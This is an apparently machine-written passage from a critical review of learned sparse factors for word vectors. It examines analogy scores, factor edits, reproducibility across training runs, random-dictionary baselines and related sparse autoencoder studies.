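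Two of the three falls in accuracy were with GloVe. Its accuracy on adverbs formed from adjectives fell from 43.15 to 42.24 per cent, a difference of only nine questions. In another subtask, GloVe fell from 95.95 to 91.44 per cent and skip-gram from 76.43 to 71.55 per cent. That subtask could be plurals or comparatives, which both have 1,332 questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the clustering caused all three falls.

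The size of the second fall gives some support to this explanation. The condition can only remove candidate words, so it makes a correct answer wrong only when it removes the right word. GloVe had a net loss of 60 correct answers in that subtask, so in at least 60 questions the right word must have had too little activation on the chosen group. Those words may have been active on a near-duplicate factor that ended up in a different group, but they would also fail the condition if the group was a poor choice for the subtask. Checking which factors are active on the words that failed could distinguish these explanations.

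### Information that the arithmetic lacks

The comparison is uneven because plain arithmetic uses only the three words in the question. The factor-group rule appears to use the subtask's category lists too, since the program has to know which words are male to compare "queen" with them. It also needs a group that someone has matched to the subtask, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they did the matching. If they tried several groups on the test questions and kept the best, that would raise the scores further.

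*Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) provides some evidence on how much category lists achieve without factors. It tests two methods. The first averages the offset over many word pairs instead of taking it from one, so that the oddities of single words cancel out ("queen" is also the name of a band). The second trains a simple classifier to recognise words of the right category, such as female words, and multiplies its probability for each candidate by the candidate's cosine similarity to C. The classifier for each question was trained without that question's word pair.

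The last column of the next table weights the 14 subtasks equally. For Zhang and colleagues, it is an average of their published subtask scores.

| Vectors | Method | All questions | Average over subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram (Drozd and colleagues) | Arithmetic | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| | Averaged offset | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| | Classifier | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Skip-gram (Zhang and colleagues) | Arithmetic | 72.7% | 67.3% |
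| | Factor groups | 76.6% | 72.0% |
| GloVe (Drozd and colleagues) | Arithmetic | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| | Averaged offset | 79.1% | 74.2% |
| | Classifier | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| GloVe (Zhang and colleagues) | Arithmetic | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| | Factor groups | 78.0% | 75.6% |

With skip-gram, the category lists alone bring larger gains than the factor groups do. With GloVe, averaging the offset raises the average over subtasks by 6.4 points, slightly more than the 5.7 points from factor groups. However, the factor groups also raise the score over all questions by 5.3 points, while neither method of Drozd and colleagues raises it. These comparisons are only rough because the two teams used different sets of vectors.

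A proper control would use the same vectors, questions and category lists, and change only what the condition measures. Instead of activation on a learned group, it could use the classifier's score, or activation on a group that comes from a random dictionary and is matched to the subtask in the same way. Researchers would also need to choose the groups using half of the word pairs and test them on the other half.

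Even if the classifier did just as well, the experiment would still show that the dictionary contains groups which separate third-person verbs or past tenses from other forms, in agreement with the labels. The dictionary was finished before the subtasks were introduced, whereas the classifier needs a list of female words to learn from. But the higher scores don't show that the factors improve word vectors, because the vectors themselves don't change. As Drozd and colleagues point out about their own method, a better search only recovers information that was already in the vectors.

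### Criticism of analogy tests

Linzen criticised the arithmetic itself, noting that if "scream" and "screaming" are close neighbours, a program may find "screaming" without the offset. To measure this effect, Linzen tested a program that ignored A and B and returned the nearest neighbour of C. It got 70 per cent of plurals right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right plural in 45 per cent of cases. Over all categories, the arithmetic averaged 60 per cent on one set of skip-gram vectors, and the nearest neighbour about 24 per cent. The offset therefore does help, but the amount varies widely between categories.

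Linzen also reversed the analogy questions. If the step from Chicago to Illinois is the same as the step from Sacramento to California, the steps back should also match. But accuracy on American cities and states fell from 69 to 17 per cent when the program had to find the city from the state. Several cities share a state, so a single step from state to city is unlikely. Accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90 to 53 per cent, even though each country has one capital.

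Most programs exclude A, B and C from the possible answers, and the method hardly works without this exclusion. When Linzen allowed all words, the nearest word to B − A + C was C itself in 93 per cent of cases and B in another 5. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on the standard test fell from 74 to 21 per cent when they lifted the exclusion. Their paper is about social bias, and its best-known example is the question "man is to doctor as woman is to what", for which the program returns "gynecologist" with the exclusion and "doctor" without it. Zhang and colleagues report 72.70 per cent for ordinary arithmetic on skip-gram vectors, so they almost certainly excluded A, B and C in their analogy test.

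In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) used BATS, a larger test with 40 relations and 98,000 questions. Both the arithmetic and the classifier method found the right answer less often the further it was from C. They conclude that an analogy score largely measures whether a set of vectors happens to keep the words of a given relation close together.

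They also show that the result depends heavily on the example pair. Ten pairs such as "tell" and "retell" should each turn "marry" into "remarry", but only "apply" and "reapply" did. "Acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", "engage" and "reengage" to "eloped", and "arrange" and "rearrange" to "marrying". In principle, a factor should be less sensitive to the oddities of any one pair, because it draws on many words. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the arithmetic with people's judgements of how similar two relations are, and found that it captures some relations better than others.

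The main reply to the critics accepts that the test is flawed but maintains that the regularities exist. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, take the score apart. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, a candidate answer D scores

C·D + (B − A)·(D − C) + (B − A)·C.

The last term is the same for every candidate. C·D measures how similar D is to C, and the middle term measures whether the two steps point the same way. In a widely used set of word2vec vectors, C·D was large, and the middle term was always positive and nearly always smaller than C·D.

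However, the middle term can be positive just because words of the same type lie close together. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, any step from a country to a capital will point roughly the same way, even a mismatched one such as France to London. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within each relation and found that, for several popular sets of vectors, the true steps were more nearly parallel than the shuffled ones. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, add that the effect is weak, with most steps closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but still stronger than for mismatched pairs.

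Factor groups only help with categories. A "country" group can rule out "shanghai" as the partner of "beijing", but it can't separate "china" from "japan", because both are countries. That choice still depends on the vectors. The improved scores are therefore evidence that factors mark categories such as "country" or "past tense", but they don't show whether factors represent relations such as "capital of".

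Nobody has a settled theory of why the vector arithmetic works as well as it does. One proposal, which Zhang and colleagues cite, is that "king" and "woman" appear together in the same contexts as "man" and "queen" do. Fournier and Dunbar checked this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16 per cent of the required word pairs from BATS occurred within five words of each other, and for those that did, millions of other pairs typically had contexts that matched better. Vectors trained on the same text still solved analogies about as well as expected.

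### Tasks made from factors

Zhang and colleagues also used their factors to invent three new analogy tasks. "Ideology" goes from words such as "collectivism" to "collectivist", "profession" from "entertain" to "entertainer" or "poem" to "poet", and "adjective to verb" from "marginal" to "marginalize". These are the scores before and after adding the factor-group condition:

| Vectors | Ideology | Profession | Adjective to verb | All three |
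|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 56.00 → 56.00 | 27.78 → 38.30 | 8.97 → 13.46 | 40.53 → 44.44 |
| fastText | 93.33 → 93.33 | 65.79 → 77.19 | 62.82 → 65.38 | 80.42 → 84.34 |
| CBOW | 56.50 → 58.67 | 36.55 → 45.03 | 16.03 → 16.67 | 44.54 → 48.45 |
| GloVe | 82.00 → 85.50 | 36.26 → 53.80 | 24.36 → 26.28 | 59.56 → 67.21 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 600, 342 and 156 questions, which would come from 25, 19 and 13 word pairs. If so, GloVe gets three more questions right on "adjective to verb" and CBOW gets one more. The questions also aren't independent, since each word pair appears in many of them. Only "profession" shows a substantial gain with all four sets of vectors.

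fastText is far ahead on all three tasks before any help from factors, presumably because it reads letter sequences and endings such as "-ist", "-er" and "-ize" largely give the answer away.

Plain arithmetic doesn't use factors, so its scores are a fair test of whether each relation has a regular offset. GloVe's 82 per cent on "ideology" suggests that the factor led Zhang and colleagues to a regular relation that the standard test leaves out. The improvement from adding the condition is much harder to interpret. If they picked the words for "profession" because "poet" and "lawyer" activate the profession factor and "poem" and "law" do not, then requiring activation on that factor's group is bound to favour the right answers. They showed the profession factor with GloVe vectors, and GloVe also gained the most on that task, 17.5 points against 8 to 12 for the others. Circularity would produce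 this pattern, but GloVe gained the most on the standard test as well.

Using pairs that somebody else collected would avoid the problem. BATS, which predates the factors, contains 50 pairs of a verb and a noun in "-er", such as "bake" and "baker". If the profession group helped on those pairs too, that would be stronger evidence than the same gain on 19 pairs that Zhang and colleagues chose themselves.

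### Adding and subtracting factors

The edits are simpler than the analogies. Zhang and colleagues add 4 units of a factor to a word vector, or subtract 4 units, and look up the nearest word. Factors have length 1 and word vectors have an average length of 7.2, so the change is large but still shorter than a typical word. They give eight examples:

| Starting word | Edit | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
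| good | + 4 superlative | best |
| king | + 4 female | queen |
| Italy | + 4 national | Italian |
| unwise | + 4 negative prefix | prudent |
| hospital | + 4 vehicle | ambulance |
| soldier | − 4 military | man |
| dancers | − 4 profession | dance |
| kindle | − 4 book | ipad |

Most of these results are what the labels predict, and "ambulance" is an especially good example. But "prudent" is strange. "Unwise" already has a negative prefix, so adding more of that factor should not reverse its meaning. Zhang and colleagues still count the edits as successful.

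The paper may have printed a plus sign where the factor was subtracted, which would explain the result. Alternatively, the factor may not stand for negative prefixes, or "prudent" may have been close to "unwise" all along. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they fit the same sentences, and people write "it would be prudent to wait" as readily as "it would be unwise to wait". If the program wasn't allowed to return "unwise", it might have returned "prudent" even without the edit. Repeating the lookup with a minus sign, and then with no factor, would probably show which explanation is right.

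Zhang and colleagues don't mention whether they excluded the starting word, and it makes a big difference to how impressive the edits are. Suppose "king" and "queen" both have length 7.2. Adding 4 units of a factor then makes "queen" nearer than "king" only if

cos(queen, factor) − cos(king, factor) > 1.8 × (1 − cos(king, queen)),

where 1.8 is 7.2 divided by 4. If the cosine between "king" and "queen" is 0.75, the difference on the left has to be more than 0.45. That is possible, but only just, because even the word closest to the "female" factor has a similarity of only 0.56 with it. For two words with a cosine of 0.5, the required difference is 0.9. Edits that lead to more distant words, as "soldier" to "man" may, would therefore be hard to achieve if the starting word were allowed to win. With the starting word out of the way, an edit only has to change the order of its neighbours, and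 a word that was already the nearest neighbour needs no change at all.

There is also no reported success rate. A thousand factors and a large vocabulary allow a huge number of edits, and eight good examples could come from ten attempts or from several hundred. Nissim and colleagues describe how misleading such a selection can be. In a 2019 paper on social bias, the words of the analogy questions were accidentally put in the wrong order, which reversed their intended meaning. The researchers still found answers that seemed to support their point by looking further down the list of nearest words.

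A better experiment would choose the words in advance, for example 50 masculine words with known feminine partners. It would add the "female" factor to each, allow the starting word as an answer, and count how often the partner is the nearest word to the result. Repeating the count with no edit, with an unrelated factor, and with the average offset from other pairs would show how much of the success is due to this factor. Words with no feminine form, such as "table", should mostly remain their own nearest word after the edit.

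### A removal test

Even a perfect success rate would mean only that the "female" direction leads from masculine words to feminine ones in the vector space. A program that takes word vectors as input might still ignore this direction.

Whether a system uses a factor depends on the system as well as on the word vectors. Suppose a simple classifier sorts words by a score, w·x, where x is the word vector and w is a list of learned weights. If a word contains an amount α of a factor φ, removing the factor changes the score by −α(w·φ). This change is zero when the weights are at right angles to the factor, no matter how readable the factor is or how well it turns "king" into "queen".

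Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but the experiment would not be difficult. One could take a trained program that sorts news articles by subject from their word vectors, subtract the "medical" factor from every word that contains it, and run the program again without changing its weights. If the program relies on this factor, it should make more mistakes on articles about medicine and hardly any more on articles about sport. Almost any damage to the input will reduce accuracy somewhat, so for comparison one would also subtract an unrelated factor and, separately, a random direction, changing the same words by the same distance each time.

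The program must not be retrained after the factor is removed. If it were, it could learn to use other signs of medicine in what remains of the vectors, and the test would show whether the information exists elsewhere rather than whether the original program used this factor.

Subtracting a factor at its measured activation removes too little of it, because the sparsity penalty makes activations too small. In the earlier example, a word contained 2 units of a factor and the method gave 1.5, so subtracting 1.5 would leave a quarter of the factor behind. One could instead recompute the amounts without the penalty, using only the factors that are active on the word. Near-duplicate factors can also hide the effect of a removal, since a second medical factor could make up for the loss of the first. Removing one factor at a time might then suggest that neither matters, so the whole group has to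 be removed together.

The closest thing to a removal in the analogy literature is a variant of Drozd and colleagues' classifier method. When the task is to find the plural of "phone", the difference between singular and plural makes "phones" less similar to "phone". Drozd and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to tell the two categories apart and gave less weight to the dimensions it relied on. On inflected forms, accuracy rose from 65.2 to 72.2 per cent with vectors made by singular value decomposition, but by less than half a point with GloVe and skip-gram. This shows that the search for similar words was sensitive to those dimensions, at least in the first kind of vector. It doesn't show that other programs using the vectors are.

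Skip-gram factors can also be tested on the original training task, which is to predict a word's neighbours. Anyone who has kept the context vectors can remove the "female" factor from "queen" and see which predicted neighbours change. If the label is right, "her" should become less likely, while "throne" should stay about the same. Researchers run comparable tests on language models by editing a factor inside the model and measuring how its output changes.

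## Whether another run or a random dictionary would do as well

A factor can have a readable list of top words, pass a word intrusion test and lead from "king" to "queen", and still be an accident of one training run. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run might divide up the same word vectors differently. Readable lists might also appear without any learning, since similar words lie close together and almost any direction has some cluster of words at its far end. Testing for both problems requires comparing the dictionary with others trained from different starting numbers and with dictionaries of random directions. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison, so most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders for language models.

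### Matching the factors of two runs

The order of the factors in a dictionary is arbitrary, so factor 59 of one run need not resemble factor 59 of another. Researchers therefore pair factors by cosine similarity. The simplest rule gives each factor its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several factors can then share a partner. Suppose one run has factors A and B, and the other has X and Y. A has a cosine of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while B has 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y, so both A and B are nearest to X. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Here it pairs A with Y and B with X, which averages 0.825, compared with 0.5 for the other pairing.

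Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this method on two autoencoders with 32,768 factors each. Both learned from one layer of the language model Pythia 160M and received the same eight billion words and word pieces in the same order. They differed only in the seed, which fixes the random starting numbers. Each factor has one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder, and Paulo and Belrose counted a factor as shared if both directions matched it to the same factor in the other run with cosines of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42 per cent of their factors. With about 131,000 factors on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the factors in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

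Readable factors did not always reappear in other runs. One run had a factor for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test, but the factor had a cosine of only 0.10 with its partner in the other run. On average, though, factors that appeared in more runs had more accurate descriptions.

Two random directions in the 300 dimensions of a word vector typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in absolute value, so a match at 0.7 between factors from two runs would almost never happen by chance. It would mean that something about the word vectors leads the search to similar factors each time, though not necessarily the words' meanings. For example, the factor in fastText vectors that seems to respond to the letters "ing" would probably turn up in every run.

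Word factors may well be more reproducible than the factors in these autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues penalise the sum of the activations, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with that kind of penalty than with a fixed number of active factors. They also found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. They cite earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, trained with the same kind of penalty, in which runs shared over 90 per cent of their factors. For word vectors themselves, Arora and colleagues found that the atoms from repeated runs overlapped substantially, but Xia and Zhu complained of unstable results.

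A low match rate can also exaggerate how much separate runs disagree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely each factor is to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. They found that stable factors carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict text, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. But in tests on artificial data with known features, separate runs could find the same low-dimensional subspace and still divide it into different factors.

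For example, non-negative combinations of three factors set 120 degrees apart can reach every point in a plane. If a second run finds three factors rotated 60 degrees from these, the best match for each has a cosine of 0.5, so no factor counts as shared even though both sets cover the same plane.

The same could happen to Zhang and colleagues' several past-tense factors. A test of their dictionary should therefore also compare whole groups, by measuring how closely the past-tense group from one run can rebuild the past-tense factors from another. If the word vectors are also new, cosines between factors are uninformative because the axes of the two embeddings are unrelated. One can instead correlate the activations of two factors over the words in both vocabularies.

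### Changing the size of the dictionary

Changing only the number of factors, while keeping the same seed, also produces different factors. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 factors on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They wanted to know whether the factors form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

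Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding factors to it from a larger one. An added factor lowers the error if the smaller dictionary lacked its information, and raises the error if the dictionary already had it, because the sum then includes the same component twice. Factors whose closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the error, so the smaller dictionaries were missing some information.

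Other factors in the larger dictionaries combined several smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain why with three colours and three shapes. Six factors can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine factors, one for each combination such as "blue square", add no information but give a sparser description, because only one is active at a time. The factor for royal women in the earlier example had the same advantage. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the factors themselves. It broke a factor for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such parts resembled factors in the smaller dictionaries.

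They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several. A "female" factor in Zhang and colleagues' dictionary of 1,000 factors might therefore be replaced by narrower ones in a dictionary of 3,000, without either dictionary being wrong.

Stitching needs a small change to work on word factors. Zhang and colleagues solve for the activations from scratch, so adding a factor can never raise the lowest achievable total, because its activation can stay at zero. The useful measure would be how much more the factor lowers the total than a random direction does.

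### The case for stable factors

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that much of this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They assume that every vector is exactly a sum of at most K atoms from a dictionary of M, in non-negative amounts, and that the atoms are distinct enough that no mixture of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. If the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, a smaller dictionary can rebuild every vector exactly only if it uses at least 2K factors for some vectors.

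In practice the full list is probably far longer than any dictionary. Their recovery principle therefore concerns dictionaries that are too small, and states that these still contain the most common atoms. An atom is certain to be among the m learned factors if

p ≥ C × T(m),

where p is the share of inputs that contain the atom, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

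If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, so that the tenth is a hundredth as common as the first, the theorem's guarantee covers only about √m of a dictionary's m atoms, ignoring constants. That is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 and about 32 for one of 1,000. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations and suspect that a stronger theorem is possible.

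The theorem also rests on assumptions that training may not meet. The dictionary's error must be within a constant multiple of the lowest possible error, and the number of active factors must suit the data. No atom may occur only alongside another, which rules out a "Chinese" factor that never occurs without a "country" factor. A second theorem allows for families with one general atom and two specific ones. It guarantees factors that are active on the right inputs, though their directions can differ from the atoms' directions.

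Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama Embed Nemotron 8B, using 90 million texts. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 factors and again required a cosine of 0.7 for a match. In dictionaries of 4,096 factors, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini factors and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron factors had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 factors on five selections of texts. Any two of these dictionaries shared 26 to 59 per cent of their factors, whereas most pairs of selections shared no principal components and no pair shared more than 15 per cent.

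These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they appear to. About 70 per cent of 4,096 factors is roughly 2,900, which is only 2 per cent of the largest dictionary's 131,072. Two dictionaries of that size could share all 2,900 and still differ on most of the rest. In both studies, factors that were more common tended to be more reproducible, although Paulo and Belrose also found common factors that appeared in only one run.

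The experiments also suggest that general factors do not always keep splitting as dictionaries grow. A factor for words that begin with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries and recovered in the largest. The drop in accuracy disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active factors as the largest, so requiring too much sparsity may have caused it. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the equivalent would be setting λ too high.

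A factor can be stable without being an atom. If royal women are a common subject in every selection of texts, a combined factor for them could reappear every time. The comparison with principal components shows that similar data alone do not make every method's results agree. Cluster centres would be a tougher comparison, because they also lie where the data are dense.

### Dictionaries with random parts

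Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary might be no more readable than a random one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines in which some part stays at its random starting values or close to them:

- The frozen decoder has random factors that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each factor is active.
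- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random factors, but each may turn as long as its cosine with its starting direction remains at least 0.8.
- The frozen encoder has random weights for detecting each factor. Training adjusts the factors and the thresholds at which they become active.

Korznikov and colleagues compared these with fully trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One test measures how well the single most relevant factor identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Another edits the model by replacing some activations for one city with those for another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. These are the results for one design, BatchTopK, with an average of 160 factors active:

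| Version | Share of variance explained | Identifying a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability with a detection test, on which guessing would score 0.5. In their main result, the baseline scored 0.87 and full training scored 0.90.

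The close scores in interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which still learns a good deal. A factor that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen factor has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but an approximate match may be enough for these tests. When they tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, editing fell to 0.68 and concept identification to 0.64.

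The versions with fully frozen parts did worse on editing than their scores suggest. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would get roughly 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or about 0.5 overall, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than no edit. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained version scored 0.527. Similar scores on that model are therefore weak evidence that random factors edit as well as learned ones.

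The frozen decoder is a more serious challenge on concept identification, where it scored 0.69 with directions that training never touched, against 0.72 for learned ones. With 73,728 factors, almost any concept will correlate with some of them. Across all of Korznikov and colleagues' models and baselines, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on this test, in 20 of 30 on editing and in all 30 on explained variance. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

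### Features known in advance

They also tested the autoencoders on synthetic data built from known features. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, and each autoencoder had 3,200 factors. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows the same number of active factors for every vector, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

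This is further evidence that a good reconstruction is not enough. It also shows how the recovery principle can fail in practice. The principle assumes a nearly optimal error. The dictionaries were large enough for every feature, but training stopped at solutions with much higher error than the true features would have given.

This test is probably harder than the word-vector problem. By the earlier rule of thumb, K log(N/K), identifying 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions, which is all these vectors had, whereas the word vectors in the earlier example had about twice as many as they needed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran an easier artificial test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and only five active on average. They confirmed that autoencoders with an ordinary sparsity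 penalty could recover nearly all the features if the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

### Models that have learned nothing

In their main experiment, Heap and colleagues randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. In one version, they replaced all of these numbers with random ones that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything else. A third version was the model before training. They trained autoencoders on each version, had a language model describe 100 factors from each autoencoder, and tested the descriptions by fuzzing.

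For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, so the test could not distinguish them. It can, however, detect meaningless factors. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell near chance. The test distinguished trained from randomised versions better in smaller models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

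The factors themselves were different. In the random models, many responded to a single word or word piece, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The language model described this factor as nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something, although the examples shared only the letters "Stark".

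To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each factor's activation across words and word pieces. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one word, and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. High entropy alone doesn't indicate learning, because the control had the highest entropy. But only the trained models had factors with both high entropy and accurate descriptions, meaning that these factors responded to many different words with something in common.

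Random layers can preserve structure that was already in their input. If a word vector is x = Φα + ε, multiplying it by any table of random numbers W gives

Wx = (WΦ)α + Wε.

The factors have changed, but the activations α have not, so each factor is still active on the same words. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their input look sparser than it was. They do not determine which effect matters more in random transformers.

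A useful baseline has to break the connection between the vectors and the text. Multiplying every GloVe vector by the same random matrix is not enough, because it would leave most of the structure in place, and a dictionary trained on the result could be as readable as one trained on the original vectors.

Heap and colleagues ran one test of this kind, in which they trained autoencoders on GloVe vectors and on random vectors with the same mean and variance, then compared how much of the variance each could explain at a given sparsity. The gap between GloVe and random vectors was smaller than the gap between their artificial sparse data and the corresponding noise. The result comes from a single run, and they did not examine whether the GloVe factors were readable.

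### Chance findings among many factors

Baselines like these test a whole dictionary. When someone searches thousands of factors for those related to a particular property, some will match well by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this problem with knockoffs, a method from statistics.

For each factor, the program generates fake activations without using the property being tested. These should have the same correlations with the other factors as the real activations. A classifier then predicts the property from the real and fake activations together, and the program subtracts the size of the fake factor's weight from the size of the real one's. For an irrelevant factor, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative differences estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance.

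Enkhbayar applied this to 512 of the most active factors in an autoencoder for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 factors, with the expected share of false findings limited to 10 per cent. Enkhbayar concludes that the remaining 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations, but the test cannot support this, because a good factor for something unrelated to film reviews, such as the names of chemical elements, would also fail it.

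The guarantee also depends on the fake activations behaving like the real ones. Enkhbayar drew the fakes from a bell-shaped distribution, but real activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the 10 per cent figure is only approximate.

Knockoffs would suit a question such as which of Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 factors indicate the past tense. All the factors could be tested at once, because a vocabulary has far more words than that. However, the classifier may give weight to only one of two near-duplicate factors, so a factor that fails the test may still be related to tense.

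### Three baselines for word vectors

The easiest baseline to run keeps the real word vectors and replaces the 1,000 learned factors with random directions. The program then solves for the activations as usual, with λ adjusted so that a word has about as many active factors as before. Unlike a frozen decoder, this dictionary has no trained encoder that could compensate for poor factors. If blinded judges find its word lists as coherent as the learned ones, the coherence comes from how the vectors of similar words cluster, and learning the factors did not improve it.

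There is some reason to expect learned factors to match words more closely than random directions do. If word vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the closest of a million words to a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.28 with it. For the twelve factors that Zhang and colleagues compared with words, the cosines are 0.56 to 0.80. But real word vectors are not spread evenly, so the comparison should include random directions with the same covariance as the word vectors, meaning the same variation and correlation across dimensions.

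A tougher comparison would use the vectors of 1,000 randomly chosen words as factors. Templeton's dictionary of selected word vectors did about as well with judges as Faruqui and colleagues' learned factors, which suggests that a dictionary can be readable without newly learned directions. If random words did equally well, the learned dictionary would need another advantage, such as lower reconstruction error or better grammatical factors.

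Another baseline is a full dictionary trained on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real GloVe vectors. The comparison covers the fit, the agreement between runs and the bright bands in the heat maps of factor groups. It leaves out word lists because any words attached to random vectors would be arbitrary. PCA finds its directions from covariance alone. If vectors with nothing else in common with GloVe can be rebuilt just as well from equally few factors, the good fit is no evidence that words are made of sparse parts. If two runs agree much more often on the real vectors, the agreement must depend on something beyond covariance. Heap and colleagues used random vectors with the same mean and variance as GloVe, but matching the correlations between dimensions as well would make the test stricter.

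For the third baseline, one shuffles all the words in the training text, trains new word vectors on the shuffled text, and then trains a dictionary on those vectors. Every word occurs as often as before, but its neighbours are now random. Any factor that still appears must come from word frequency, spelling or the training method rather than from how people use words.

When GloVe is trained on shuffled text, the additional numbers b and b′ can absorb most of the effect of frequency, so the vectors fit mainly noise. Some effect may remain because GloVe trains only on pairs that occur. A rare pair with an expected count of 0.01 gets a count of 1 when it occurs, which is a hundred times too high. If the factors that collect rare or common words reappeared in shuffled text, this distortion would be a likely cause. In fastText, words ending in "ing" would still share letter sequences after shuffling,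 so "walking" and "dancing" could end up together on a readable factor.

Shuffling words only within each document would distinguish topical factors from grammatical ones. Articles about hospitals would still contain "nurse" and "clinic", so the "medical" factor should remain. The "superlative" factor should mostly disappear if it depends on the words immediately around "strongest" and "funniest".

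Judges should see lists from the learned dictionary and the baselines in random order, without knowing which is which. If judges got 75 per cent right for one dictionary and 65 per cent for another, with 300 lists from each, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about seven points, small enough to tell the dictionaries apart. Repeating the dictionary training with ten new seeds would take only about a day on one gaming graphics card.
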